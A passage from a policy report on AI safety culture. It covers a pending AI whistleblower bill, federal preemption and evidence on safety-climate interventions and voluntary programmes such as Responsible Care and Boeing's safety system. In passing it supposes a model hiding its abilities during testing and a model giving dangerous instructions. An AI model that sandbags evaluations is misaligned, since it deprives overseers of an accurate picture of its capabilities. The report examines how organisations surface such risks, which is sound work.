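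The bill had not passed by 5 November 2026. Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In June he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a vote to begin debating the defence bill failed in July and that the Senate had still not started by early November. If Congress does not act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses. Grassley's Democratic co-sponsors could reintroduce the text.

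California's protections are less secure than they look, because Congress may override state AI laws. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) identifies Representative Jay Obernolte as the main sponsor of the House version of the whistleblower bill. He also helped write a broader draft on AI. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that this draft included its own whistleblower protections and a three-year block on state laws governing how companies develop models. The draft has since become several bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to the office of Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner (quoted in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

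In a December 2025 letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups urged Congress to pass the whistleblower bill without replacing state protections. They added that the bill would fulfil its potential only if there were meaningful AI laws. Part of the bill protects people who report breaches of federal law, which is of little use while few federal laws set requirements for AI developers.

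### Trade secrets and unfounded reports

Employers can reasonably worry about what a whistleblower takes with her. To prove that a model is dangerous, a tester might copy test results, source code or even instructions for getting past its safeguards, which could help a competitor or a criminal. The Right to Warn signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, and SB 53 and the federal bill limit who can receive reports to authorities and people inside the company. Some reports would also help the company keep its secrets, since the federal bill covers lapses that could let someone steal the company's technology.

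That does not remove the conflict entirely. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not be covered. The whistleblower bill protects only "lawful" acts, so a company could argue that an employee who handed over a secret lost the bill's protection. Congress could settle this by extending the 2016 immunity to confidential reports of danger. Until then, an employee would be safer describing the problem to a regulator and letting the regulator demand the documents.

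Companies also fear that staff will make unfounded reports, out of spite or to protect themselves from a dismissal they expect. An investigation takes time even when it finds nothing, and it can delay a product or damage an innocent manager's reputation. The federal bill would protect only employees who reasonably believe what they report, so it would not cover someone who invented a story. A company that had already documented an employee's poor work could also show that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

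The bill would still protect someone who made an honest mistake if the belief was reasonable, but courts may struggle to decide what is reasonable when experts disagree about the danger. A judge can understand a tester's record of a model giving dangerous instructions, but a colleague who suspects that the model is hiding its abilities may have only an odd pattern in the test results and an argument that many in her field reject. No court has yet had to decide whether that evidence would make her belief reasonable.

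## Can a deliberate programme change a culture?

Laws and bonuses change what an individual tester stands to gain or lose from a report. NIST predicts a broader change, in which a risk-aware culture follows once an organisation has its structures in place. Researchers have deliberately tried to change safety climate or psychological safety in factories, hospitals and a pharmaceutical company, but few have used a design that could show whether the attempt worked. In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn found only "a handful" of studies that tested a programme for safety climate, and listed eight.

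### What would count as proof

Suppose an AI company runs a safety campaign after a serious incident, and its staff's average safety climate score rises from 3.2 to 3.5 out of 5. The score might have risen anyway, because companies tend to start campaigns after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually better. To rule this out, the company needs a comparison group that did not take part. It should also assign the groups at random, since managers who volunteer for a safety campaign probably care more about safety already.

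The campaign may also have taught staff which answers the company wants to hear. A change in behaviour is better evidence, especially if the person recording it does not know which teams took part. The change also has to outlast the programme, because people often behave differently while someone is paying attention to them. If scores fall back once the trainers leave, the company has changed its climate for a few months but has hardly changed its culture.

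The strength of the evidence depends more on the number of teams than on the number of people. Members of a team share a boss and influence one another, so 300 workers in 26 teams provide much less evidence than 300 unconnected workers.

### Telling supervisors what their workers heard

Dov Zohar, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, has worked on safety climate since 1980. His programmes target supervisors, because workers see them every day and depend on them for rewards. Zohar (2016), in slides for a symposium, describes a programme from 2002 that combined a leadership workshop with personal feedback. He judged it partly by whether workers wore earplugs, which an observer can check without asking anyone's opinion.

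*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) describes the best test of his approach, a randomised trial at a company that builds sections of large metal structures. The manufacturing division had 364 workers in 26 teams. A random number generator assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to receive none.

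Students telephoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times of the working day. They asked each worker about his last conversation with his supervisor, and how much safety, speed and teamwork had each seemed to matter to the supervisor. Each supervisor in the feedback group then had two sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. He saw his workers' average answers as three bars on a graph, beside the average for the other supervisors in the group, and chose a target for each bar to reach by the next session. The two graduate students who ran the sessions had about an hour's training and gave no advice on how to reach the targets.

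By the second round of calls, workers in the feedback group thought safety mattered much more to their supervisor (2.78 on a three-point scale, up from 1.84) and speed much less (1.41, down from 2.27). Both figures changed little in the control group. Before and after the twelve-week programme, workers completed a questionnaire and two outside safety consultants inspected every team's work area. The last column of the table shows the change in the feedback group minus the change in the control group.

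| Measure | Feedback teams, before and after | Control teams, before and after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Workers' reports of their own safe behaviour (1 to 5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 | +0.21 |
| Teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.92 to 3.44 | 2.67 to 2.71 | +0.48 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 | −0.29 |
| Consultants' safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 | +1.92 |

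The audit result is the most persuasive, because the consultants did not know the purpose of the study or which teams had received feedback. Members of the control group also reported safer behaviour at the end, although their supervisors had received no feedback. The phone calls may have made these members think about safety. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the programme with all of the 0.39-point rise in the feedback teams, although nearly half of that rise may have had another cause.

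The trial covered only 26 teams at one company. One supervisor refused to take part because he was about to retire, so the researchers moved his team to the control group and replaced it, which slightly weakens the randomisation. The published averages for messages about teamwork go as low as 0.77, although the lowest answer on the scale was 1, so these data contain an error or use an unexplained scale. Supervisors also knew that somebody would call their workers to ask what they had said, and they may have talked more about safety only while the calls continued. A survey a year later could have tested this, but Zohar and Polachek had to cancel it because the company changed owners. They report that the effect seemed to last for at least some participants, but they base this on casual conversations, which are weak evidence.

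### Six weeks of one-to-one meetings

A much larger trial tested whether managers can increase psychological safety. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) randomly assigned about 1,000 teams at the drug company Novartis and its Sandoz division to three groups. The teams had more than 7,000 employees in over 65 countries. For six weeks in autumn 2021, managers in two of the groups received emails asking them to hold regular one-to-one meetings with each team member. A one-page guide told managers in the first group to ask about the person's needs and aspirations. The guide for the second group suggested removing obstacles to the person's work. Managers in the third group were told only that the company was studying meeting habits.

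Castro and colleagues measured psychological safety with two statements from the company's regular survey about teams: "Different perspectives are valued in my team" and "I feel safe sharing feedback with colleagues". In teams whose managers asked about personal needs, the average score rose by 1.8 points compared with the control group, from about 83 out of 100. The increase with the guide on removing obstacles was 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

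The effect was small, about a sixth of the typical spread between teams, but the programme cost almost nothing. Some managers probably ignored the emails, so the effect may have been larger on teams whose managers followed them. Teams that started in the lowest third gained 4.4 points from the meetings about personal needs, while those in the highest third gained nothing, perhaps because they already scored above 90.

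Managers did change their behaviour. Calendar records for 138 teams show that managers who received the guide on needs held about 0.4 more meetings a month with each person, compared with an average of 1.4 beforehand. However, the researchers have no such record of whether employees raised more concerns, and they measured the results immediately after the six weeks. Only about half of the teams had enough survey replies for the main analysis.

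A separate survey about the company as a whole included a statement closer to what a worried tester needs to believe: "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences". Agreement rose by only 0.2 points in the group that discussed personal needs. Castro and colleagues interpret this as no effect, but the estimate is imprecise and is also compatible with a rise of about 2 points, as large as the one within teams. The trial therefore gives no evidence that a better relationship with one's manager makes people less afraid of the company, but does not rule it out.

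In the abstract of a May 2025 version, Castro and colleagues add that the programme was particularly effective for junior leaders and for majority-male teams. Subgroup findings need to be replicated elsewhere, because a researcher who compares enough subgroups will usually find some difference by chance.

### Managers who visited the wards

According to Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, asking staff about problems can also make matters worse. Many American and British hospitals had adopted programmes in which senior managers visit the wards to hear about hazards. The idea spread after one healthcare system reported that its visits had improved safety climate. But when seven hospitals elsewhere tried such a programme, only two kept it up for three years. Those two reported better staff perceptions of safety, but nobody reported how perceptions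 had changed at the other five.

Tucker and Singer drew 92 American hospitals at random to avoid studying only enthusiasts, then randomly chose 24 of them to run an 18-month programme from January 2005. Twenty completed it. The chief executive and other senior managers each spent between 30 minutes and two hours watching work in an operating theatre, intensive care unit, emergency department or ward. They also held meetings where staff could talk about safety, and then decided with the local manager which problems to tackle. Staff and managers identified 1,245 problems in all.

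Tucker and Singer compared 56 hospital areas that had the programme with 138 areas in hospitals that did not. Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving in their area. After adjustment for differences such as hospital size, the programme lowered their ratings by 0.17 points. With the margin of error, the drop could be anywhere from almost zero to about a third of a point, so the damage may have been slight, but a benefit is unlikely.

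Individual results varied widely around the average. In one medical and surgical ward, nurses complained that the medication room was too small for two people to prepare medicines at the same time. A senior manager watched them try, and the hospital moved the work to a bigger room. Ratings on that ward rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In an emergency department elsewhere, staff reported long waits for laboratory results, and the manager spent the whole meeting asking them to rank the problems. The department solved none of the problems, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. At a third hospital, the problems went to a patient safety committee. The safety officer there said that raising awareness without resolving anything "becomes a bone of contention".

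Ratings rose more in areas where a larger share of the solved problems were easy to fix, for example by buying a cart for protective equipment. They also rose more where a senior manager was personally responsible for a larger share of the problems. Tucker and Singer overstate both effects. They report that an increase of 27 percentage points in the share of easy problems went with a one-point improvement in ratings, but their regression implies 0.27 points. For senior managers' responsibility, they report 0.79 points, but the regression implies about 0.18.

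The hospitals chose which problems to solve and whom to put in charge, so these comparisons are not randomised. A well-run ward may solve more easy problems and also improve for other reasons. The analysis of easy problems also covers only 24 areas in eight hospitals.

The ratings are opinions. Hospitals refused to share their records of safety incidents, and later public figures on patients' outcomes showed no clear relationship with the programme. Nurses who had just spent a meeting listing hazards may have rated their ward lower because they knew more about it, even if it had become no more dangerous.

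### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Checklists let us compare completing a form with using it as intended. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity and the planned procedure, which the team goes through together at set points in an operation. It is meant to aid memory and also to improve communication, by giving a nurse who has noticed something wrong a recognised moment to mention it.

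Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to New Delhi. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, some within weeks. But Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital with its own past, so other changes in the same year could have contributed, including the attention that comes with taking part in an international study.

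In July 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced the checklist with three months afterwards. The 101 hospitals performed more than 100,000 operations in each period.

The risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and chance could explain both changes. The figures are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more deaths, so the checklist may have saved lives in Ontario, but it did not come close to halving the death rate. The patients were not simply too healthy to benefit. Most had minor operations that did not require a hospital stay, but among those who did stay, the risk of death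 was 1.71 per cent before the checklist, higher than in the eight-hospital study, and fell only to 1.58 per cent afterwards.

Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations in early 2013, and the lowest reported 91.6 per cent. A coordinator, often a nurse in the operating theatre, recorded whether the team had completed the list. These figures do not show whether the surgeon stopped to listen or somebody read out the items while everyone else carried on working. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014), Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, wrote an editorial doubting the reported compliance.

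In the title of a later article, Urbach and colleagues asked whether checklists in Ontario had been "overpromised or underdelivered". The first would mean that the 2009 study exaggerated what a checklist can do, and the second that the checklist works but many teams only ticked the boxes. Urbach and colleagues note that the studies with results as good as those of 2009 added team training or a wider safety system. Yet 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had used a special programme or training to introduce the list, so training alone does not seem to be enough.

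In a response published by Longwoods, critics of the study also questioned its method and worried that patients would suffer if hospitals gave up the checklist. Some of them had helped to introduce it across Canada, so they had first-hand experience of the programme and a stake in its reputation.

*What's New in the Patient Safety World*, a Patient Safety Solutions newsletter, describes a debate over whether the checklist itself or a change in culture improved outcomes. It reports a 2009 finding that outcomes improved even though teams did not complete every item, which favours an explanation based on how teams behave. If completing the checklist saved patients, Ontario should have done better than the eight hospitals. Completion rates are therefore a poor measure of the behaviour a form is supposed to produce, and counting signed risk reviews could mislead an AI company in the same way.

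### What staff infer from a manager's choices

Zohar and Polachek offer an explanation that fits many of these results. Almost every company says that safety comes first, so workers learn little from hearing it. They learn more from what supervisors do when safety conflicts with speed or cost, because supervisors then have to give something up. If a supervisor repeatedly chooses speed, workers conclude that the company will reward speed, whatever its official policy is.

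This also explains why it could matter how a supervisor combines the schedule and safety in a conversation. He may discuss the schedule and add at the end that everybody should work safely, or he may name the safety rule that people are most likely to break under that schedule. Similarly, the manager of an AI team could say "be careful", or specify which test the team must finish before the release even if that delays the release by a week.

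On this account, asking for concerns and then ignoring them can do more harm than not asking. An employee who reports a hazard to the chief executive and sees no change now has evidence that managers will not act, and may have only suspected this before. Reporting again then carries the same personal risk with a lower chance of a fix. *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm than good*, a summary from the Harvard School of Public Health, advises hospitals to act on known problems before collecting reports they cannot deal with. This is consistent with the finding that companies with busy hotlines face fewer lawsuits, because managers at those companies also followed up more often.

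The experiment by Bronkhorst and colleagues, which studied 520 healthcare staff in five organisations, supports the same conclusion. Staff who took part in a safety programme had better climate and behaviour scores afterwards than the control group. Among participants, scores were higher for those who had seen working procedures improve and whose supervisor supported the effort. But employees who already think well of their workplace may be quicker to notice improvements.

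None of these trials randomly varied how managers resolved conflicts between safety and output, which is the weakest part of the evidence. Zohar and Polachek's trial changed what workers recalled their supervisors saying. The fall in reported workload suggests that supervisors also eased the pressure, but they talked more about safety and less about speed at the same time, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these changes.

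One result from the hospitals seems to count against the explanation that staff judge managers by what they are willing to give up. If that is right, solving the most dangerous problem should impress nurses more than buying a cart. But Tucker and Singer found no relationship between solving the problems that scored highest for danger and frequency and the change in nurses' ratings. However, 88 per cent of the 24 areas in this analysis had solved their top problem. Only about three had not, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Tucker and Singer instead prefer the explanation that small repairs add up and teach people how to solve problems.

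The other disappointing results are compatible with the explanation but do not confirm it. Novartis employees learned more about their own manager but nothing about how the company treats people who object, so one would expect scores to improve for the team but not for the firm. Ontario hospitals had a reason to report using the checklist, but no new reason to let a nurse delay a surgeon. But the imprecise estimate at Novartis would explain the result there just as well, and so would an exaggerated benefit in the 2009 study for the result in Ontario.

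### Which of NIST's suggestions resemble a tested programme

None of these trials took place at an AI developer, and none tested the Playbook, but some tested measures similar to actions that NIST suggests under Govern 4.1. *Improving safety climate through a communication and recognition program for construction* (Sparer, Catalano and colleagues, 2016) reports a further trial, on incentives. It compared four building sites that had a safety communication and recognition scheme with four similar sites that did not, for about five months each.

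| Action suggested under Govern 4.1 | Closest trial | How the action differs |
|---|---|---|
| Build a harm-prevention mindset into the whole lifecycle | Feedback to factory supervisors, which improved climate and audit scores | NIST suggests a policy, while the trial changed daily conversations |
| Promote effective challenge through audits, red-teaming or lines of defence | Surgical checklists, with a large benefit in eight hospitals and no clear benefit in Ontario | The surgical team checks its own work, while effective challenge needs independent reviewers |
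| Create incentives for a safety-first mindset and critical review | Recognition on building sites, and the laboratory experiments on bankers' pay | The building scheme aimed at physical hazards, and the bankers made simulated decisions |
| Protect whistleblowers | None of these trials; one-to-one meetings did not measurably reduce fear of speaking one's mind in the firm | A meeting offers no protection against dismissal |
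| Include legal, compliance and risk staff from the start of design | None of these trials | |

The factory in the first row already had a formal safety policy when the trial began, which weakens the row's apparent support for NIST. Managers introduced the project to narrow the gap between that policy and what happened on the shop floor. The 13 control teams worked under the same policy throughout, and their audit scores did not improve. At this company at least, the policy without the feedback had left considerable room for improvement.

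An AI company with a few dozen teams could run a similar trial cheaply. It would pick half of its team leaders at random and ask their engineers, every few weeks, what had seemed to matter in the last conversation about a release. Only the chosen leaders would see the answers. Outside reviewers who did not know which leaders had been chosen could then check the teams' records for tests that staff had cut short and known flaws left unfixed past their deadline. They should check the records again a year later, because none of the three randomised trials described here in detail has shown that its effect lasted after the programme ended.

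Such a trial would reach only the decisions that team leaders control. Before their audits began, Zohar and Polachek excluded every hazard that depended on senior managers, so their result does not cover those hazards. They suggest extending the feedback to higher managers and expect the effects to filter down, but they did not test this. At an AI developer, senior executives usually set the launch date, and a team leader who has become more careful may still have no authority to move it.

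## Does joining a voluntary framework change conduct or only documents?

The researchers in those trials decided what participants would do and then measured the result. A company that adopts the AI RMF decides what adoption involves, and usually nobody outside the company measures the result. Its engineers may start to work differently, or its lawyers may write policies that the engineers never read. Sociologists have studied the second outcome since the 1970s, and voluntary programmes in other industries give some idea of when it happens.

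### Two kinds of decoupling

The standard explanation comes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan's "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977). It argues that organisations often adopt departments, job titles and procedures because outsiders see these as signs of a properly run organisation, whether or not they help with the work. A company with an ethics board, for example, may find it easier to win the trust of investors, customers and courts. If the structure suits the company's work badly, the company keeps it for outsiders to see, lets people work as before, and avoids looking closely at whether the two match. This can happen without anyone lying, since a manager can sincerely believe in a policy that his staff ignore.

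Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described another kind of decoupling in "From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk" (2012), in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does not serve its purpose. Suppose an AI developer requires a red-team exercise before every release. A team that skips the exercise and fills in the form afterwards is not following the policy. But if every team runs the exercise and the testers look only for rude answers, severe hazards remain even though the policy is being followed. Bromley and Powell thought this second kind of case was becoming more common, because outsiders increasingly demand proof that organisations have done what they promised. An inspector can catch a skipped exercise by comparing the form with the testers' calendars, but that check would not show whether the testers had looked for severe hazards.

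Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why inspections often fail to detect useless exercises. Auditors rarely have the time or knowledge to judge the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has a system for checking its own work. Organisations respond by producing whatever an auditor can verify. For example, an auditor can confirm that a reviewer signed every release form, but not whether the reviewer would have dared to refuse.

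These ideas explain a gap between documents and conduct after someone has found it, but they are less useful for predicting which companies will have one or how large it will be.

### Stated values at 444 companies

NIST's reading list for Govern 4.1 includes one attempt to measure whether companies' conduct matches their documents. *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, by Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull in MIT Sloan Management Review, compares the official values of 444 large organisations with what employees wrote about those values on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers.

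They measured how much a company emphasised a value by dividing the weight equally among all the values it listed. Charles Schwab listed four values, including innovation, so innovation received a weight of 25 per cent. Quicken Loans listed 19, so innovation received 5 per cent. To measure practice, they calculated what share of the reviews mentioning a value were favourable about it. They then ranked each company within its industry on both measures for nine common values.

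They concluded that the two were not correlated. All nine coefficients were very weak, and those for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity were negative. According to the endnotes, the correlations for agility, innovation and respect were statistically significant, which slightly complicates this conclusion. But with 444 companies, a correlation of about 0.1 is enough to pass the usual significance test, and would account for only 1 per cent of the differences between companies.

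Safety was not among the nine values. The reviews were also voluntary, and people who love or hate an employer may be more likely to write one. Some companies may publish a value because they know they lack it, which would lower the correlation even if publishing it did some good. The study is a good reason to ignore a statement of values when judging a company's culture. It is weaker evidence about Govern 4.1, where NIST asks for practices as well as policies.

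### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Much of the public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

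The programme had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices. Like the items of the AI RMF, the practices specified what companies had to set up but not the results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose how much and how, and could meet the requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members who persistently broke the code, but it expelled nobody for this in the 1990s.

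King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) examined whether the programme reduced pollution, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, counting a pound of the most toxic as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they calculated was normal for its size and branch of the industry.

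Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. This is an example of selection, a difference caused by who joins. King and Lenox suggest that such companies had more to gain from membership because it could serve as a "smoke screen" that made them hard to tell apart from cleaner firms. If something went wrong, they could also cite the code as evidence that they had not been negligent.

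Membership did not seem to make companies cleaner. Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, but that test relied on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at their old pace. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

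Later studies used more data and handled selection differently. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are outside pressures that push some companies to join but should not otherwise affect pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

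The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a 69 per cent reduction. Matching members with similar non-members instead lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15 per cent of the same baseline. The larger figure assumes that pressure from pollution regulators leads companies to join but does not itself make plants safer. This is doubtful, because a manager who expects a pollution inspection may also fix safety problems.

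If both results are right, the difference may come from who is harmed. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its staff, while pollution mostly harms neighbours. Companies would then follow a voluntary code mainly where it also protects them.

King and Lenox hoped that independent checks would help, and from 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members at 1,136 plants before and after the change and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. These results don't rule out a modest benefit, but the auditors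 were certifying management systems, and Power would have predicted that they could do so without changing much in the plants.

The programme may also have protected chemical companies from the effects of each other's accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one company did more harm to the others after Bhopal, but less once the industry had set up the programme. Given the results on accidents, investors may have had good reason to treat members as safer. Or the programme may have protected reputations without making the plants safer, which is the sort of benefit Meyer and Rowan described.

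### Safer workplaces, or safer firms joining?

The best result for a voluntary standard comes from OHSAS 18001, which sets out how a company should manage its workers' health and safety. Like Responsible Care, it requires processes and does not set a maximum number of injuries, but a workplace can claim certification only after an outside auditor has approved it, which the early Responsible Care did not require.

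Researchers can separate selection from the effect of certification by comparing changes over time, as in this invented example.

| Injuries per 100 workers a year | Before certification | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that obtain the certificate | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Factories that do not | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

After certification, the certified factories have 1.5 fewer injuries per 100 workers than the uncertified ones. They already had 1.0 fewer before, because safer factories were more likely to become certified (selection). Both groups improved, but the certified factories improved by 0.5 more, which is the difference-in-differences estimate of certification's effect.

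Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, matched certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones, using certification records from 1995 to 2016 and government data on injuries. They found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and that certification reduced the number of cases by a further 20 per cent.

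This is a substantial benefit, but the method cannot rule out every other cause. A company might hire a better safety manager in the same year it seeks certification, and the estimated benefit would then include the effect of the manager's work. Results elsewhere are less encouraging. Researchers who compared certified workplaces with more than 12,000 others found that the risk of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification and did not fall further afterwards. Preparing for the audit may have caused the early difference, or safer workplaces may have been more likely to seek certification. In Spain, the standard attracted firms in more dangerous industries, and certification was only weakly related to accident rates.

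The American result also concerns ordinary workplace injuries, which at BP did not indicate the risk of an explosion. Employers already have reasons to prevent injuries, since they lose a worker for a time and usually pay more for insurance.

### When self-policing is more than symbolic

Law professor Jodi Short and management scholar Michael Toffel tried to find out why some voluntary programmes work better than others. They studied one in which the EPA reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. Companies that join promise to police themselves, but they may not keep that promise.

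*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), which uses data on industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act, found that companies were more likely to follow through on promises to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. A company that knows inspectors visit everybody has less reason to fear that honest effort will put it at a disadvantage. Companies were also more likely to follow through when they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that promises to reform under such a threat may mainly want to avoid the punishment.

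Companies with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation did least for the companies that most needed to change. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, as reported in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), found that sites that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution and that regulators inspected them less, but the evidence for both effects was strong only among sites with clean records. The EPA could tell which sites had clean records because it had years of inspection results, whereas no public body has a comparable record for AI developers.

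Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's wish to do the right thing but cannot replace enforcement. King takes a compatible view in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he says effective programmes have a way to discipline members, an impartial party to check them, and a forum where members can revise the rules. The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, had the first two. King and Lenox report that it twice gave the NRC its own critical assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

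### The survey that British banks paid for

British banks set up the Banking Standards Board in 2015, after a parliamentary commission condemned the industry's conduct. Membership was voluntary, and subscriptions paid for the board's work. It could not punish anyone. Its main tool was an annual survey of members' staff, which began in 2016 and had more than 70,000 respondents by 2018.

The survey measured nine characteristics, including honesty, openness, accountability and shared purpose. Its questions covered specific experiences and fears as well as opinions. In the early surveys, more than a quarter of respondents said they would worry about the consequences for themselves if they raised concerns about how the firm worked. Each bank received its own results privately and could see how it compared with others, but only the industry-wide pattern was made public.

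Scores generally improved between 2016 and 2017 and then levelled off. They rose again during the first year of the pandemic, when staff may have been judging how their employer treated them in an emergency. These changes are hard to attribute to the survey because there was no comparison group, and because in 2016 the regulators had begun to hold senior bankers personally responsible for failures in their areas, which gave managers a separate reason to improve.

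The board renamed itself the Financial Services Culture Board in 2021 to include other kinds of firm, and closed in 2023 after losing the support of some large members. Banks said they could now carry on the work themselves, though they would lose the comparison with their rivals. The board's history shows that competitors will share sensitive data about culture for several years if nobody publishes their individual results. It also shows that members can end a voluntary measure by withdrawing their support, which Australian banks could not have done with APRA's survey.

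### Boeing's safety management system

Boeing is a closer test of whether documents change a culture, because outsiders examined both. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the company listed safety among its "enduring values". In 2020 the FAA accepted Boeing's safety management system under a voluntary programme. The law required airlines, but not American aircraft manufacturers, to have such a system. Boeing's participation was not entirely voluntary, though, since it had promised to introduce a system when it settled earlier FAA cases in 2015.

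By 2020, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. A panel of 24 experts from government, airlines, manufacturers, unions and elsewhere read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, studied Boeing's staff surveys and held more than 250 interviews. It reported to the FAA on 26 February 2024.

The panel found that Boeing's procedures reflected the frameworks of the FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. An audit of the documents alone could have ended with that finding. But the panel also found that the procedures were complex, changed constantly and left employees confused about their part in the system. Many of those interviewed could not show that they knew the system's purpose. Senior managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture differently, and some employees doubted that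 the new system would last.

The same gap affected how staff raised concerns. Boeing had several reporting channels, but staff were unsure which to use or what happened to a report. Some doubted the channels would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit of employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf so that managers had fewer chances to punish them, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible.

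An accident that the panel had no mandate to investigate gave its 53 recommendations more weight. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2025 that workers at Boeing had removed the plug during a repair and put it back without four bolts. Boeing's rules required a record of the removal, which would have prompted an inspection, but nobody recorded it. The investigators blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight by the company.

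Much of what has changed since then is compulsory. In April 2024 the FAA published a rule that requires large aircraft manufacturers to have a safety management system and gives them about three years to comply. The agency also limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after checking Boeing's progress. Boeing simplified its procedures, added training and reported a steep rise in employees' reports, which could reflect more faults, less fear of reporting or both. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with the independence of safety staff. The violations occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well the later reforms worked.

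Boeing's employees did not understand its system, even though the system had been accepted and the company had a regulator and a settlement. An AI company that adopts Govern 4.1 has fewer reasons to make sure its staff understand their own system.

### What the AI RMF leaves out

The table compares what each voluntary programme demanded of participants.

| Programme | Condition of entry | Who checks | What a poor performer can lose |
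|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Membership of the trade association | The company itself | Membership, though the association expelled nobody |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | The same, with certification | Outside auditors | Certification and membership |
| OHSAS 18001 | An audit | Outside auditors | The certificate |
| The EPA's self-policing programme | Reporting and correcting violations | EPA and state inspectors | The reduction in penalties |
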